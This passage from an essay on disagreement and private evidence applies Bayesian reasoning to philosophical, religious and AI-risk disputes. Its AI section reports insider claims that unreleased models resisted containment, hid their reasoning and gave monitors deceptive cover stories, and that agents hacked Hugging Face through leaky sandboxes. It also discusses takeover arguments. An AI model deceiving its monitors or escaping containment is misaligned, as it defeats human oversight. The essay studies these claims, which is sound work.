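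Whitaker adds that some definitions of "peer" rule out such an explanation. If calling Lewis a peer means he is as likely as van Inwagen to be right about free will, that estimate already includes any private evidence either of them has. Van Inwagen would be counting his insight twice if he then used it to favour his own side.

### Conee on peers who see their evidence as different

Earl Conee, whose chapter is also in the Feldman and Warfield volume, argues that peers can reasonably reach different conclusions because they have reasonable beliefs about how their evidence differs. His example uses the metaphysical principle that any things whatever make up a further thing. If it is true, your left shoe and the Moon make up an object. Two students, Smith and Jones, consider the principle. Smith has an intuition that it is true. Jones has no intuition about it, though she knows about Smith's,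 and neither has any other evidence.

Their professor, whom they have every reason to trust, tells them that an intuition is evidence only for the person who has it. He argues that this best explains how eminent philosophers can know all about one another's intuitions and still reasonably disagree. The students find the argument convincing. Both can now reasonably think that Smith should believe the principle and that Jones should not.

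Conee first considers finishing the argument by claiming that a belief is reasonable for Smith if she reasonably thinks it is. He rejects this claim because people can make reasonable mistakes about what is reasonable, for instance by overlooking a defeater. He therefore relies on two weaker claims. The first is that Smith's justified view that she should believe the principle gives her at least some reason to believe it. The second is that Jones's justified view that she should not believe it weakens any support she gets from knowing about Smith's intuition. Smith may then reasonably be more confident than Jones, even though each knows everything relevant about the other's evidence.

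The argument works even if the professor is wrong, because it requires only that students could have good reason to believe him. Conee suspects that the professor is wrong. He finds it "quite mysterious" why knowing about another person's intuition, however well one knows about it, should always support a claim less than having the intuition oneself.

This makes his conclusion easier to defend but less useful to van Inwagen. Suppose a police chief both detectives trust wrongly tells them that nobody should rely on another detective's informant. Maya and Paul might then reasonably ignore each other, but they would still be discarding good evidence, and they should stop once they learned that the chief was mistaken. Jones also has no intuition *against* the principle. If she had one, both students should trust their own intuitions according to the professor's theory, but the theory would give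 neither a reason to think hers was stronger.

### What would show that evidence is stronger

According to the abstract of *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, White (2009) asks whether people should treat their own minds and other people's as more or less reliable instruments. If they should, it seems that nobody can reasonably trust their own convictions over someone else's without prior reason to think themselves more likely to be right. White suggests that the situation may not be quite that bad.

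A record of past success is the most direct reason of this kind. Suppose Maya doesn't know which kind of informant she has, but ten of the cases he spoke about are now closed. The chance that he is a good informant rises from 50% to 91% if he was right in nine of them, and falls to 21% if he was right in seven. Even a short record can be informative, though King warns that track records are often hard to get.

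Someone outside the dispute has to settle which answers were right. Adam Elga argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that it would be absurd to look back at every case in which you and an adviser disagreed, assume that she made most of the mistakes, and conclude that you are the better judge. If Maya and Paul have disagreed about 20 cases, each could use this method to claim to have been right in all 20. They need confessions, fingerprints, or other evidence that both accept.

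The record should also be on the kind of question in dispute. Pasnau imagines a student who gets 90% of arithmetic problems right overall, but 98% of word problems and only 60% of graphing problems. When he and a classmate disagree about a word problem, he should compare his 98% with her record on word problems, if he knows it. Similarly, van Inwagen could infer little about his intuitions on free will from a good record in logic, unless there were some reason to think that people who are good at one are good at the other.

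*Calibration* is a more specific kind of record. People are well calibrated if the claims they are 90% sure of turn out to be true about 90% of the time, and the claims they are 60% sure of about 60% of the time. The detectives needed this ability to know when to hold firm. Calibration isn't enough on its own, since someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated but has no special insight into coins. A person with strong evidence can also give high credences and usually be right.

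Predictions are most useful when people record them in advance. A mathematician who says she felt certain of a theorem before anyone proved it may have forgotten the false conjectures she also felt certain of. If she writes down ten conjectures today, with her confidence in each, her colleagues can check them as proofs and refutations appear. People who forecast elections or progress in AI can do the same. But a prediction can favour one side of a dispute only if the other side expected something different. If Maya and Paul both predict that the burglar will turn out to have had a key, finding the key doesn't show whose informant is better.

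Confidence and vividness are much weaker signs. Pasnau's student may feel sure of his answer after working through a graphing problem. If he feels this way after every graphing problem, his credence should stay at 60%. If he feels sure only some of the time, and is right more often when he does, his confidence is some evidence that he's right. But he can learn this only by checking his record, however sure he feels.

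Whitaker disagrees. In Christensen's case of two savants who "see" opposite answers about whether a number is prime, Whitaker thinks a clear and vivid seeming is reason enough to hold firm, even against a peer who reports an equally vivid one. He argues that it would be odd to call the seeming irrelevant when a savant's past successes came from such seemings. That is a good reason for a savant to trust her seeming when she is alone, but it gives her no advantage over the other savant, whose seemings have been right just as often.

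Van Inwagen and Lewis lacked even this much, because nobody can check insights about free will the way one can check a savant's answers by doing the division. Van Inwagen could report how compelling incompatibilism seemed to him, but he could not find out how often philosophical claims that seemed that compelling to him were true.

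## Whether different kinds of private evidence can offset each other

Maya and Paul, the two detectives, each relied on an informant, so their private evidence was of the same kind. People who disagree often have different kinds of private evidence. Maya might have a tip that Lefty is guilty, while Paul, who has examined break-ins for twenty years, has a feeling that the marks on the lock are not Lefty's work. A tip and a feeling may seem too different for either to offset the other.

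But likelihood ratios apply to evidence of any kind. If Maya's tip is as strong a sign of Lefty's guilt as Paul's feeling is of his innocence, and their errors are independent, the two cancel exactly, as two tips would. The kind of evidence matters because it affects whether anyone can find out the ratio and whether the other side has evidence of equal strength.

### Five kinds

Here are five sorts of private evidence that Maya might have for thinking that Lefty robbed a shop.

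| Maya's private evidence | Can anyone check it? | Is it independent of the disputed reasoning? | Can Paul truthfully make the mirror-image claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential fact: an informant named Lefty | Yes, if a superior may see the file | Yes | Only if he has a source too |
| Remembered experience: she passed Lefty near the shop that night | Sometimes, against cameras or other witnesses | Usually, though her theory may colour the memory | Only if he remembers something that points the other way |
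| Trained skill: the marks on the lock look to her like Lefty's work | Yes, from her record in closed cases | Yes, if that record comes from other cases | Only if he has a comparable skill |
| Sense of what the shared evidence supports: the case file seems to her to point to Lefty | Hardly, until someone establishes who did it | No | Almost always |
| Knowledge of her own condition: she was sober and rested when she read the file | Partly, since colleagues might have noticed otherwise | Yes | Almost always |

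If Paul says he has a source too, a superior with access to both files can find out whether it exists. Whether one memory can offset another depends largely on who was in a position to have one. Christensen imagines that he vividly remembers having bacon and eggs for breakfast, but a friend thinks it fairly likely that he had cereal. She wasn't there and has no memory to set against his, so he can ignore her opinion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you disagree with your sister about where the piano stood in your childhood home. She lived there too and is about as good as you are at remembering those years, so her memory is evidence comparable to yours.

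A sense of what the shared evidence supports is the easiest kind of private evidence to match. Anyone who has read the same file and reached the opposite conclusion probably has an opposite sense of it, so Maya can infer that Paul does even if he doesn't say so. Maya also can't use her impression of the file to show that Paul misread it without breaking Christensen's Independence principle, since that impression is what they disagree about. Whitaker describes this as a problem of parity, in which each peer in a long disagreement may realise that things would seem just the same to them if they were wrong.

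One person's private evidence may offset only part of another's. Suppose Maya has a tip implicating Lefty as well as her impression of the file, while Paul has only an opposite impression. Both have private evidence, but if their impressions deserve equal weight, they cancel out and the tip remains, so both detectives should lean towards Lefty. This assumes that Maya formed her impression before she heard the tip. If the tip influenced how she read the file, she would be counting it twice.

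### When one person sees someone and the other doesn't

Two people's reports don't necessarily cancel out, even when they have the same kind of evidence and are equally good at gathering it. In Feldman's example, two colleagues stand at a window and only one seems to see the dean. People can miss someone who is there or seem to see someone who isn't, and one mistake may be much more common than the other.

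Suppose the quad is crowded and the light is poor. Each colleague misses a person who is there 30% of the time, but sees someone who is not there only 1% of the time. Before looking, both think there is a 50% chance that the dean is there. If he is, the chance that the first colleague sees him and the second misses him is 70% × 30%, or 21%. If he isn't, the chance that the first imagines him and the second correctly sees nobody is 1% × 99%, or just under 1%. The two reports are therefore about 21 times as likely if the dean is there as if he isn't, and both colleagues should be about 95% confident that he is.

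If *m* is the chance of missing someone who is there and *f* is the chance of seeing someone who isn't, the odds that the dean is there, starting from 50%, are

*m*(1 − *m*) / *f*(1 − *f*)

When the two error rates are equal, the odds are even and the reports cancel, as Feldman says. The odds can also favour the person who saw nothing. A keen birdwatcher may often mistake a common bird for a rare one but seldom overlook a rare one. If *f* is 10% and *m* is 2%, and one of two such birdwatchers reports the rare bird while the other reports only common ones, the odds are nearly 5 to 1 that the rare bird wasn't there.

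None of this gives the woman who sees the dean a first-person advantage, because her colleague has just as much reason as she does to conclude that the dean is there. Feldman may also still be right about his own example, in which the dean seems to be standing in the middle of the quad, since missing him there may be about as unusual as imagining him. But one has to compare how likely those two mistakes are before concluding that the reports cancel, and knowing that the colleagues have equally good eyesight isn't enough to make that comparison.

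Several reports of seeing nobody can outweigh one report of seeing somebody. If observers miss the dean 30% of the time when he is there, and report seeing him 1% of the time when he isn't, one sighting multiplies the odds that he is there by 70, and each report of nobody divides them by about 3.3. Combined with one sighting, three reports of nobody leave the dean more likely to be there than not, while four make it more likely that he isn't. This calculation assumes that the observers' errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if the same tree blocked the view of all four who saw nobody.

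### When to trust a trained intuition

Psychologists have studied trained skill more directly than any other kind of private evidence. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) explored their differences about it. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein had studied how well experienced people such as fire commanders make decisions. They expected to disagree on many issues but agreed on most of them.

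They adopt Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings to mind what the expert has learned from similar situations. For this to work, the environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, even if the expert can't say what they are. The expert must also have had enough opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The chicken sexer would qualify if he regularly found out which chicks grew into hens.

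The best illustration is a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but by asking them about particular cases, researchers identified a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, then used the findings to train new nurses. Much of the nurses' evidence had been private only because nobody had asked about it in the right way.

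Other experts do much worse. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and others of 136 studies that compared the judgment of professionals, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, with a mechanical rule such as a statistical formula. The rule did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein think the cues in these tasks were weak, and that a formula can detect weak cues and apply them consistently, so they don't conclude that the professionals were incompetent. Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers, which Kahneman and Klein attribute to the events being unpredictable.

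Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he was often right. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease.

People who lack a skill can be just as sure of their intuitions as people who have it. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. This is one reason he and Klein recommend judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning it. Larrick and Feiler similarly hold, in a later handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback, which experience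 can provide only if the task is predictable.

A nurse and a stock trader can both truthfully say that years of experience have given them a feeling they can't explain, but their feelings don't deserve equal trust. Kahneman and Klein would trust the nurse about an infant sooner than the trader about a share price, because any public information that predicted the price would already have affected it. The same person may also be skilled at one task and not at another. Auditors, for example, can be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. If an auditor and a former fraudster disagree about whether a company's books are honest, we can't tell from the auditor's general record whose feeling deserves more trust.

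Private evidence from two equally skilled people doesn't always cancel out. Suppose two nurses each get a bad feeling about 60% of infants who are developing an infection and about 5% of those who are not. One has a bad feeling about a particular infant and the other doesn't. Their reports together multiply the odds of infection by about 5, by the formula used for the dean. If 2% of infants on the ward develop an infection, this infant's risk is about 9%. The infant is probably well, but the nurse who had no bad feeling still has good reason to support a blood test.

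Van Inwagen had long practice in thinking about free will, but his conviction doesn't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Philosophers get feedback when an argument turns out to be invalid or a colleague has an objection, and they may become very good at anticipating both. But this feedback doesn't teach them when their intuitions about free will are right.

### Lackey's personal information

Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that the force of a disagreement depends partly on how confident the person was justified in being beforehand and on *personal information*, her term for what someone knows about each person's condition. I may know that I'm not exhausted, depressed or suffering side effects from medication, and know less about whether you are. Lackey thinks that people in ordinary disagreements nearly always have more of this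 information about themselves than about their opponents.

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, extends the idea of private evidence to sincerity, since I know that I'm not joking but can't be quite so sure about you. He uses this difference to explain why two versions of the restaurant case seem different. In the original, the friends work out their shares of the bill in their heads, and each should take the other's answer about as seriously as their own. In the new version, you work out your share with pencil and paper, check it several times on a calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful, and tells you that she kept getting $45. Most people feel you can stay confident in this version.

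The difference lies in what could have caused the disagreement. People often slip in mental arithmetic without noticing, so you can't use your personal information to rule out that you did. Repeated checking makes such a slip extremely unlikely, which leaves stranger explanations, such as that one of you is joking, drunk, or not really checking. You can rule out most of these for yourself but not for her.

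Suppose each friend has a 1 in 50 chance of an unnoticed slip in mental arithmetic and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a more unusual kind of lapse. You can rule out nine-tenths of the unusual lapses in your own case. If the two of you disagree after doing the sum in your heads, the chance that the mistake is hers is barely above 50%. If careful checking reduces each friend's chance of a slip to 1 in a million, the chance that the mistake is hers rises to about 90%.

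Christensen argues that this reasoning respects Independence because it doesn't use the $43 figure, and you could have worked it out before seeing the bill. Lackey, however, thinks cases of very high justified confidence show that Independence is mistaken. Ernest Sosa, another critic, says that in such a case he could fault the other person only on the basis of the disagreement itself. Christensen also relies on the fact that the two people disagree, but not on who is right, so his explanation seems to avoid begging the question.

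Your friend can reason in the same way. She knows that she isn't joking, and she may be 90% confident that the mistake is yours. Both of you can be reasonable, like the art dealers on the bad telephone line. You would each have less reason to favor your own view if you could confirm that the other was sober and serious.

Personal information is much less useful when the likely mistake is one that a sober and sincere person would make. In an example from Besong's *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Keith sees a man hide a library book under his coat and is sure that it's his student Tom Grabit. He calls out Tom's name, and the man runs. Keith's colleague Terence replies that Tom had said he would be at a conference thousands of miles away, and that Tom has an identical twin. Keith knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's, but Besong thinks it would still be dogmatic of him to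 remain just as confident. Besong concludes that personal information and high justified confidence are not always enough to justify holding firm. Christensen's account explains why. If Keith is wrong, he probably saw the twin, and being well rested would not have helped him tell the brothers apart.

People also can't notice some of their own impairments. Christensen imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra but leaves them feeling just as clear-headed. He watches tapes of earlier sessions in which he heatedly defends plainly wrong answers. If there is an even chance that today's pill was the drug, feeling clear-headed gives him no reason to trust his algebra. An observer who hasn't taken the pill can check his working without this worry.

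Mogensen relied on a difference in personal information when he explained why Wedgwood may distrust a future self who admires torture. Van Inwagen could make little use of such a difference against Lewis. He knew better than anyone that he was sober and sincere when he thought about free will, but nobody would explain Lewis's compatibilism by supposing that Lewis had been insincere in their letters for years. Christensen makes the same point about controversial subjects in general. People virtually never disagree about whether someone else is at their table, so when they do, something odd has probably happened, whereas disagreement about free will is common and needs no such explanation.

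### A felt presence of God and a felt absence

A believer may say that she has felt God's presence in prayer, and an atheist may say that he has felt God's absence. De Cruz uses religious experience to show that private evidence "works both ways", and mentions the atheist's experience as a counterpart to the believer's. Whether it is an exact counterpart depends on what the atheist means by feeling God's absence.

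He may mean that he prayed and felt nothing. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article on religious disagreement gives the related example of someone who meets only silence and no divine comfort during acute suffering. This is like the colleague's experience of looking out at the quad and seeing nobody. How much feeling nothing counts against God's existence depends on how often people would feel nothing even if God existed, and how much the believer's experience counts in favour depends on how often people would feel a presence even if God did not exist.

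Suppose that if God exists, 60% of people who pray feel a presence, and that if God doesn't exist, only 5% do. If the two people's experiences are otherwise independent, then one report of presence and one of absence together favour God's existence by about 5 to 1. An atheist will object that 5% is too low. De Cruz describes research by the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann among evangelical Christians, who learn through practice to tell God's voice from their own thoughts and often remain unsure whether they have succeeded. One of them said that what feels like the spirit moving may be a reaction to lunch. A Shinto priestess may regularly feel the presence of *kami*, the spirits that people worship at her shrine. If monotheists are right that there are no such spirits, people can sincerely feel a presence that isn't there.

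The atheist may also object to the 60%. According to the argument from divine hiddenness, which the encyclopedia article describes, a loving God who wanted a relationship with everyone would make his existence evident to everyone. Suppose 95% of people who pray would feel a presence if God existed, and 50% would feel one if he didn't. One report of feeling a presence and one of feeling nothing would now together count against God's existence by about 5 to 1.

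The two sides know roughly how common religious experiences are. De Cruz cites a survey in which 59% of Americans said they regularly have them. But each side can fit its view to that figure. A believer can say that God makes himself felt to about that many people, and an atheist can say that upbringing and practice produce the feeling in about that many. If both explanations are equally good, neither report is evidence of anything. To show that one explanation is better, a person would have to use their other views about God, which the two sides dispute, whereas the colleagues at the window could test their eyesight on people other than the dean.

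The atheist may instead mean that he has experienced the world as godless. Gellman (1992) argues in *A New Look at the Problem of Evil* that such experiences are widespread. For years he had shown his students that evil does not disprove God's existence, and even the best of them were dissatisfied without being able to say why. He came to think that they were responding to an experience and not to a bad argument. He thinks that a survivor of the Nazi death camps who loses her faith usually perceives God's nonexistence in the evil itself rather than inferring it, much as another person perceives God in the beauty of a snowflake.

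This case is much closer to symmetrical, because both people now report that something was revealed to them. Gellman models his account on William Alston's defence of religious experience. On his account, each experience justifies a belief until something defeats that belief. Stronger or more numerous experiences of God could defeat the survivor's belief, and so could an explanation of why God allows evil, if it were at least as plausible as the belief. Similar things could defeat the believer's experience, such as a more plausible explanation of what she felt.

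One can doubt whether anybody could perceive that God does not exist. *In what sense evil justifies atheism?* discusses the kind of experience Gellman describes and concludes that beliefs formed in this way need justification other than perception. Gellman replies to doubts of this sort that nobody can say in advance which experiences are possible. People would hardly have predicted that a walk in a forest could make someone feel utterly dependent on God. That is a fair reply if the question is whether people have such experiences. It doesn't show that the experiences are accurate, but it doesn't show that the feeling of dependence on God is accurate either.

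Even if both experiences are evidence of the same kind, one might be stronger. The encyclopedia article considers a believer whose experience was astonishingly intense. Other people describe theirs in equally extreme words, but words such as "utterly profound" are a poor measure of intensity. He can easily imagine that their experiences were weaker than his, but not so easily that they were stronger, so perhaps he may reasonably give his own more weight. But anyone who has had only one such experience is likely to find a stronger one hard to imagine. A child whose worst injury is a grazed knee cannot imagine much worse pain, but that gives her no reason to think that other people's injuries hurt less.

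## The private grounds cited in the dispute over AI catastrophe

A believer can report feeling God's presence and an atheist can report feeling God's absence, so both can cite private evidence. Claims to private evidence are less evenly divided in the dispute over whether artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction. *AI risk pessimists* think a catastrophe is fairly likely, and *AI risk optimists* think it is very unlikely. Several pessimists say they know things they can't fully convey, while the best-known optimists argue mostly from publicly available facts.

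### What laboratory employees say they know

Much of the evidence about the most advanced AI systems belongs to the companies that build them. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. They wrote that the companies had "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could and could not do, how well their protective measures worked, and how serious the risks were. They also wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

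The letter says that private evidence exists but hardly indicates whether that evidence suggests danger or safety. It lists human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, but also says the signatories are hopeful that people can manage the risks. An employee whose unpublished tests showed that a model was harmless would also have non-public information, and might have signed the same agreements.

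Jacob Coxon was more specific about the direction. He resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on 8 September 2026 and posted a thread that day. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes the start of the thread, where Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He also claimed that employees of both "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The next day he told Mills (2026) in an interview, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

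Gary Marcus, who thinks extinction by 2030 is a fantasy, defended Coxon against attacks on his character. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) separates what Coxon is in a position to know from what he isn't. After three years at the two companies, Coxon can presumably say what many people there think. Marcus regards some of his other claims as speculative or outside his expertise.

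Coxon's report about his colleagues is evidence of evidence. If many people who work on unreleased models fear a catastrophe, some of them may have seen something alarming in those models. Their fears may also come from one another or from published arguments, which outsiders can assess.

Some of his colleagues soon said publicly that they shared his concerns. Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. paddo adds that Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade at over 10%. paddo also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" but published a plan to keep building. Outsiders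 therefore no longer have to rely on Coxon's word that senior people at Anthropic are worried, though they still can't see any unpublished results that may have contributed to the worry.

Anonymous employees and others close to the companies have described such results. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Researchers have often monitored models by reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. The sources said the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden this reasoning or given the people monitoring them a deceptive "cover story."

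These are confidential facts that someone with access to the test records could check. Readers of the article can't, and they don't know how many of the sources saw the tests and how many heard about them from colleagues. They have better grounds for believing that the unreleased models are powerful, because some of the models' mathematical results are public. But a model can be very good at mathematics and still be under its makers' control.

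The same article reports that some insiders believe the control problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The first group's belief is the closest thing to an opposing claim from inside the companies. Mills doesn't give their reasons, so they may have seen encouraging results or may simply expect research to succeed. They also may not be optimists about AI risk, since someone can think the problem is fixable but doubt that anyone will fix it in time.

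The companies' official replies to Mills also did not say that confidential tests showed a catastrophe to be very unlikely. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead. Some employees may think that confidential tests do show a catastrophe to be very unlikely, and people who feel calm about their work have less reason to contact a journalist. But if one side has a confidential fact, it doesn't follow that the other side has one too.

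### A finding that the companies disclosed in part

The public can sometimes learn a lot about a finding without seeing it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Researchers at each company had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement makes no claim about an AI catastrophe, and the companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

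Outsiders can't examine the weaknesses, but they have several reasons to believe they exist. Two competing companies report similar discoveries, and the government has referred to these in its own announcement. The companies have also sped up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. They had planned to make the move several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They probably wouldn't go to that trouble over a finding they didn't believe.

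They have also published findings of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time, so there was less reason to keep them secret.

An AI risk pessimist could cite the December findings as a sign of how capable unreleased models have become. They are weak evidence of whether such models would act against people, since the researchers were deliberately testing what the models could do so that defenders would have time to respond. Private evidence about catastrophe would be easier to assess with similar support, for example if a government confirmed that it had seen the results of an alarming test cited by a pessimist or a reassuring one cited by an optimist.

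### Yudkowsky and Ngo on how minds work

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky bases his pessimism on a view about intelligence and does not claim access to secret test results. In September 2021 he discussed this view with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful researcher, in online conversations that they later published.

In the conversation of 5 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky considered whether people could build an AI that understood the world much better than humans do but was much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Ngo thought an AI might become far better than any human at proving theorems without wanting anything in the real world. Yudkowsky replied that people who expect this underestimate how much the abilities have in common. He compared them to driving red cars and driving blue cars, since a system that drives red cars very well will be close to being able to drive blue ones, even without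 training. In his view, an AI that can solve sufficiently hard problems will similarly be close to being able to take over the world.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that this view drew on deep models of intelligence and that it was "hard to convey this deep theoretical grasp". When Ngo suggested discussing what the abilities had in common, he said that some things "defeat my abilities as an explainer".

Nine days later, Ngo and Yudkowsky turned to expected utility, a theory on which an agent weighs each possible outcome by how good and how likely it is. Yudkowsky said that to understand the concept as he did, Ngo would need to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". One possible exercise was to work out how to drain money from an agent whose choices seemed to violate the theory, and to repeat this a few dozen times. He said that trying to convey the real source of his knowledge "feels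 doomed".

This sounds much like the insight van Inwagen thought he might have had and Lewis lacked. But Yudkowsky thinks practice might produce the insight he has in mind, which makes it closer to a trained skill. Kahneman and Klein would ask what feedback he learned it from. The money exercise provides some feedback, because a scheme for draining money from an agent either works or doesn't. But people could become very good at such exercises without finding out whether their judgments about advanced AI are correct.

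Ngo raised a similar problem when he asked for successful predictions that people had made with the theory. Yudkowsky answered that most of its predictions are already common sense, such as that people want some things more than others. He also said there were only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and human beings. Ngo replied that very clever people had been badly wrong about how well a theory fitted data they already had.

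Some of Yudkowsky's evidence is public, but he and Ngo had opposite impressions of what it supported. Yudkowsky had argued years earlier with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI would need separate training for each subject. He thought the language model GPT-3 had vindicated him, since it was simpler and generalised more widely than even he had argued for. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 supported Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's, but he also took it as some evidence against Yudkowsky's pessimism, because it could do many reasoning tasks without being much of an agent.

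An AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not settle their disagreement either. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining many shallow patterns. He wasn't sure this would work, but it was consistent with his view of intelligence.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that Ngo's estimates were predictably biased, because people who don't know what two abilities have in common will think them easier to separate than they are. Ngo replied that there was also a bias in the opposite direction, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who didn't know about eyes and ears would be too ready to assume that anything able to see could also hear.

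Ngo also relied on judgments that he could not fully defend. He called his view about theorem-proving an intuition. He had a "fairly strong" prior, or starting credence, against an AI learning to model itself by accident, and was not sure how to argue for it without hearing more about Yudkowsky's view. But he did not present his reasons as impossible to explain. Later that month, he wrote out his case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, starting from the public fact that AI had mastered challenges such as chess with far less general ability than people had expected.

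Ngo was also not an AI risk optimist in the sense used here. He agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs seemed very difficult, and he was uncertain how hard the problem would be in practice. His intuitions count against Yudkowsky's confidence, but he did not offer them as evidence that a catastrophe was very unlikely.

Yudkowsky also deliberately withheld some of his ideas. He thought whoever first built a powerful AI would have to use it to stop others from destroying the world. His public example was melting all the computer chips of the kind used for AI, but he told Ngo he had a different action in mind. He was reluctant to speculate in print about how to build human-level AI. He also said that if he had a figure for the chance of being saved by some surprising development, he would probably not publish it, though he said it was under 10%.

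These ideas are private in a different way from his grasp of intelligence, since he could have explained them and chose not to. Someone in Ngo's position would find it hard to know how much weight to give them. An unpublished idea for building AI might be a reason to expect AI sooner, but it might also not work.

### Experience of building AI

Yann LeCun relied on public argument in his interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, though he could have appealed to his experience. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technology behind today's AI, and was later chief AI scientist at Meta. He and Forlini discussed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. LeCun said that the agents had done exactly what people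 asked of them. He blamed the sandboxes, the closed test environments that should have contained the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

LeCun gave further reasons in Seoul on 12 October. He said that present AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that developers can train language models not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean). He also argued that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. LeCun's experience may help explain why he finds these arguments convincing, but other people can assess them without it.

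LeCun and some of the people he criticises agree about part of the evidence but interpret it differently. LeCun thinks many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, a fault he believes competent engineers could fix. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had named the same weakness as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, comes closer to claiming private evidence. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he said that many of the young people at AI companies who talk about extinction had never worked at large companies that develop real products for real people. He complained that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns of the same danger, had never created a company offering real services. He also mocked the insider's claim by imagining Coxon saying,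 "I'm on the inside, and I can see it."

If developing products teaches people which dangers are realistic, Jordan may have learned a skill that he could not pass on in an interview, though he doesn't quite say so. He mainly discounts other people's fears because they lack experience. This argument is weaker against Coxon, who had spent three years doing technical research on the models themselves. Experience with products is a good basis for judging whether better engineering would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It is a weaker basis for judging AI far more capable than any that exists, as is Coxon's research experience, because nobody has had feedback on such systems.

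Jordan also offers arguments that don't depend on his experience. He says that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong, and that OpenAI's experiments encouraged its agents to misbehave. He finds none of the steps in Hinton's argument for superintelligence credible, including the claim that we know how the brain works and can copy it in silicon.

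Researchers inside the laboratories draw pessimistic conclusions from their own work. One told Mills that models smarter than people could trick them, and that many of the safety methods used so far would then fail. Outsiders can follow this argument, but they have not seen how those methods performed in tests on unreleased models. Other employees may have seen the same tests and been reassured, but Mills, Forlini and Cerf quote no one who says that working on the models has made a catastrophe seem very unlikely.

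People on both sides also question their opponents' motives or state of mind. LeCun blames "paranoia" for poor decisions by some laboratory staff. Employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the risks. Jordan describes resignations like Coxon's as a moralising performance by people who claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options.

Coxon knows better than anyone else whether he is performing. Outsiders can judge his sincerity partly by what he lost by leaving, and Mills reported that he gave up his equity in Anthropic. That makes it less likely that he is performing, but a sincere researcher or professor can still be wrong about what AI will do.

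## Whether the private grounds in the AI risk dispute cancel

A pessimist's and an optimist's private grounds cancel only if they are about equally strong. One way to find out is to compare the two sides' past predictions. Neither side has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. But people on both sides have predicted how fast AI would improve, and many of those predictions can now be checked.

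### Who predicted AI progress better

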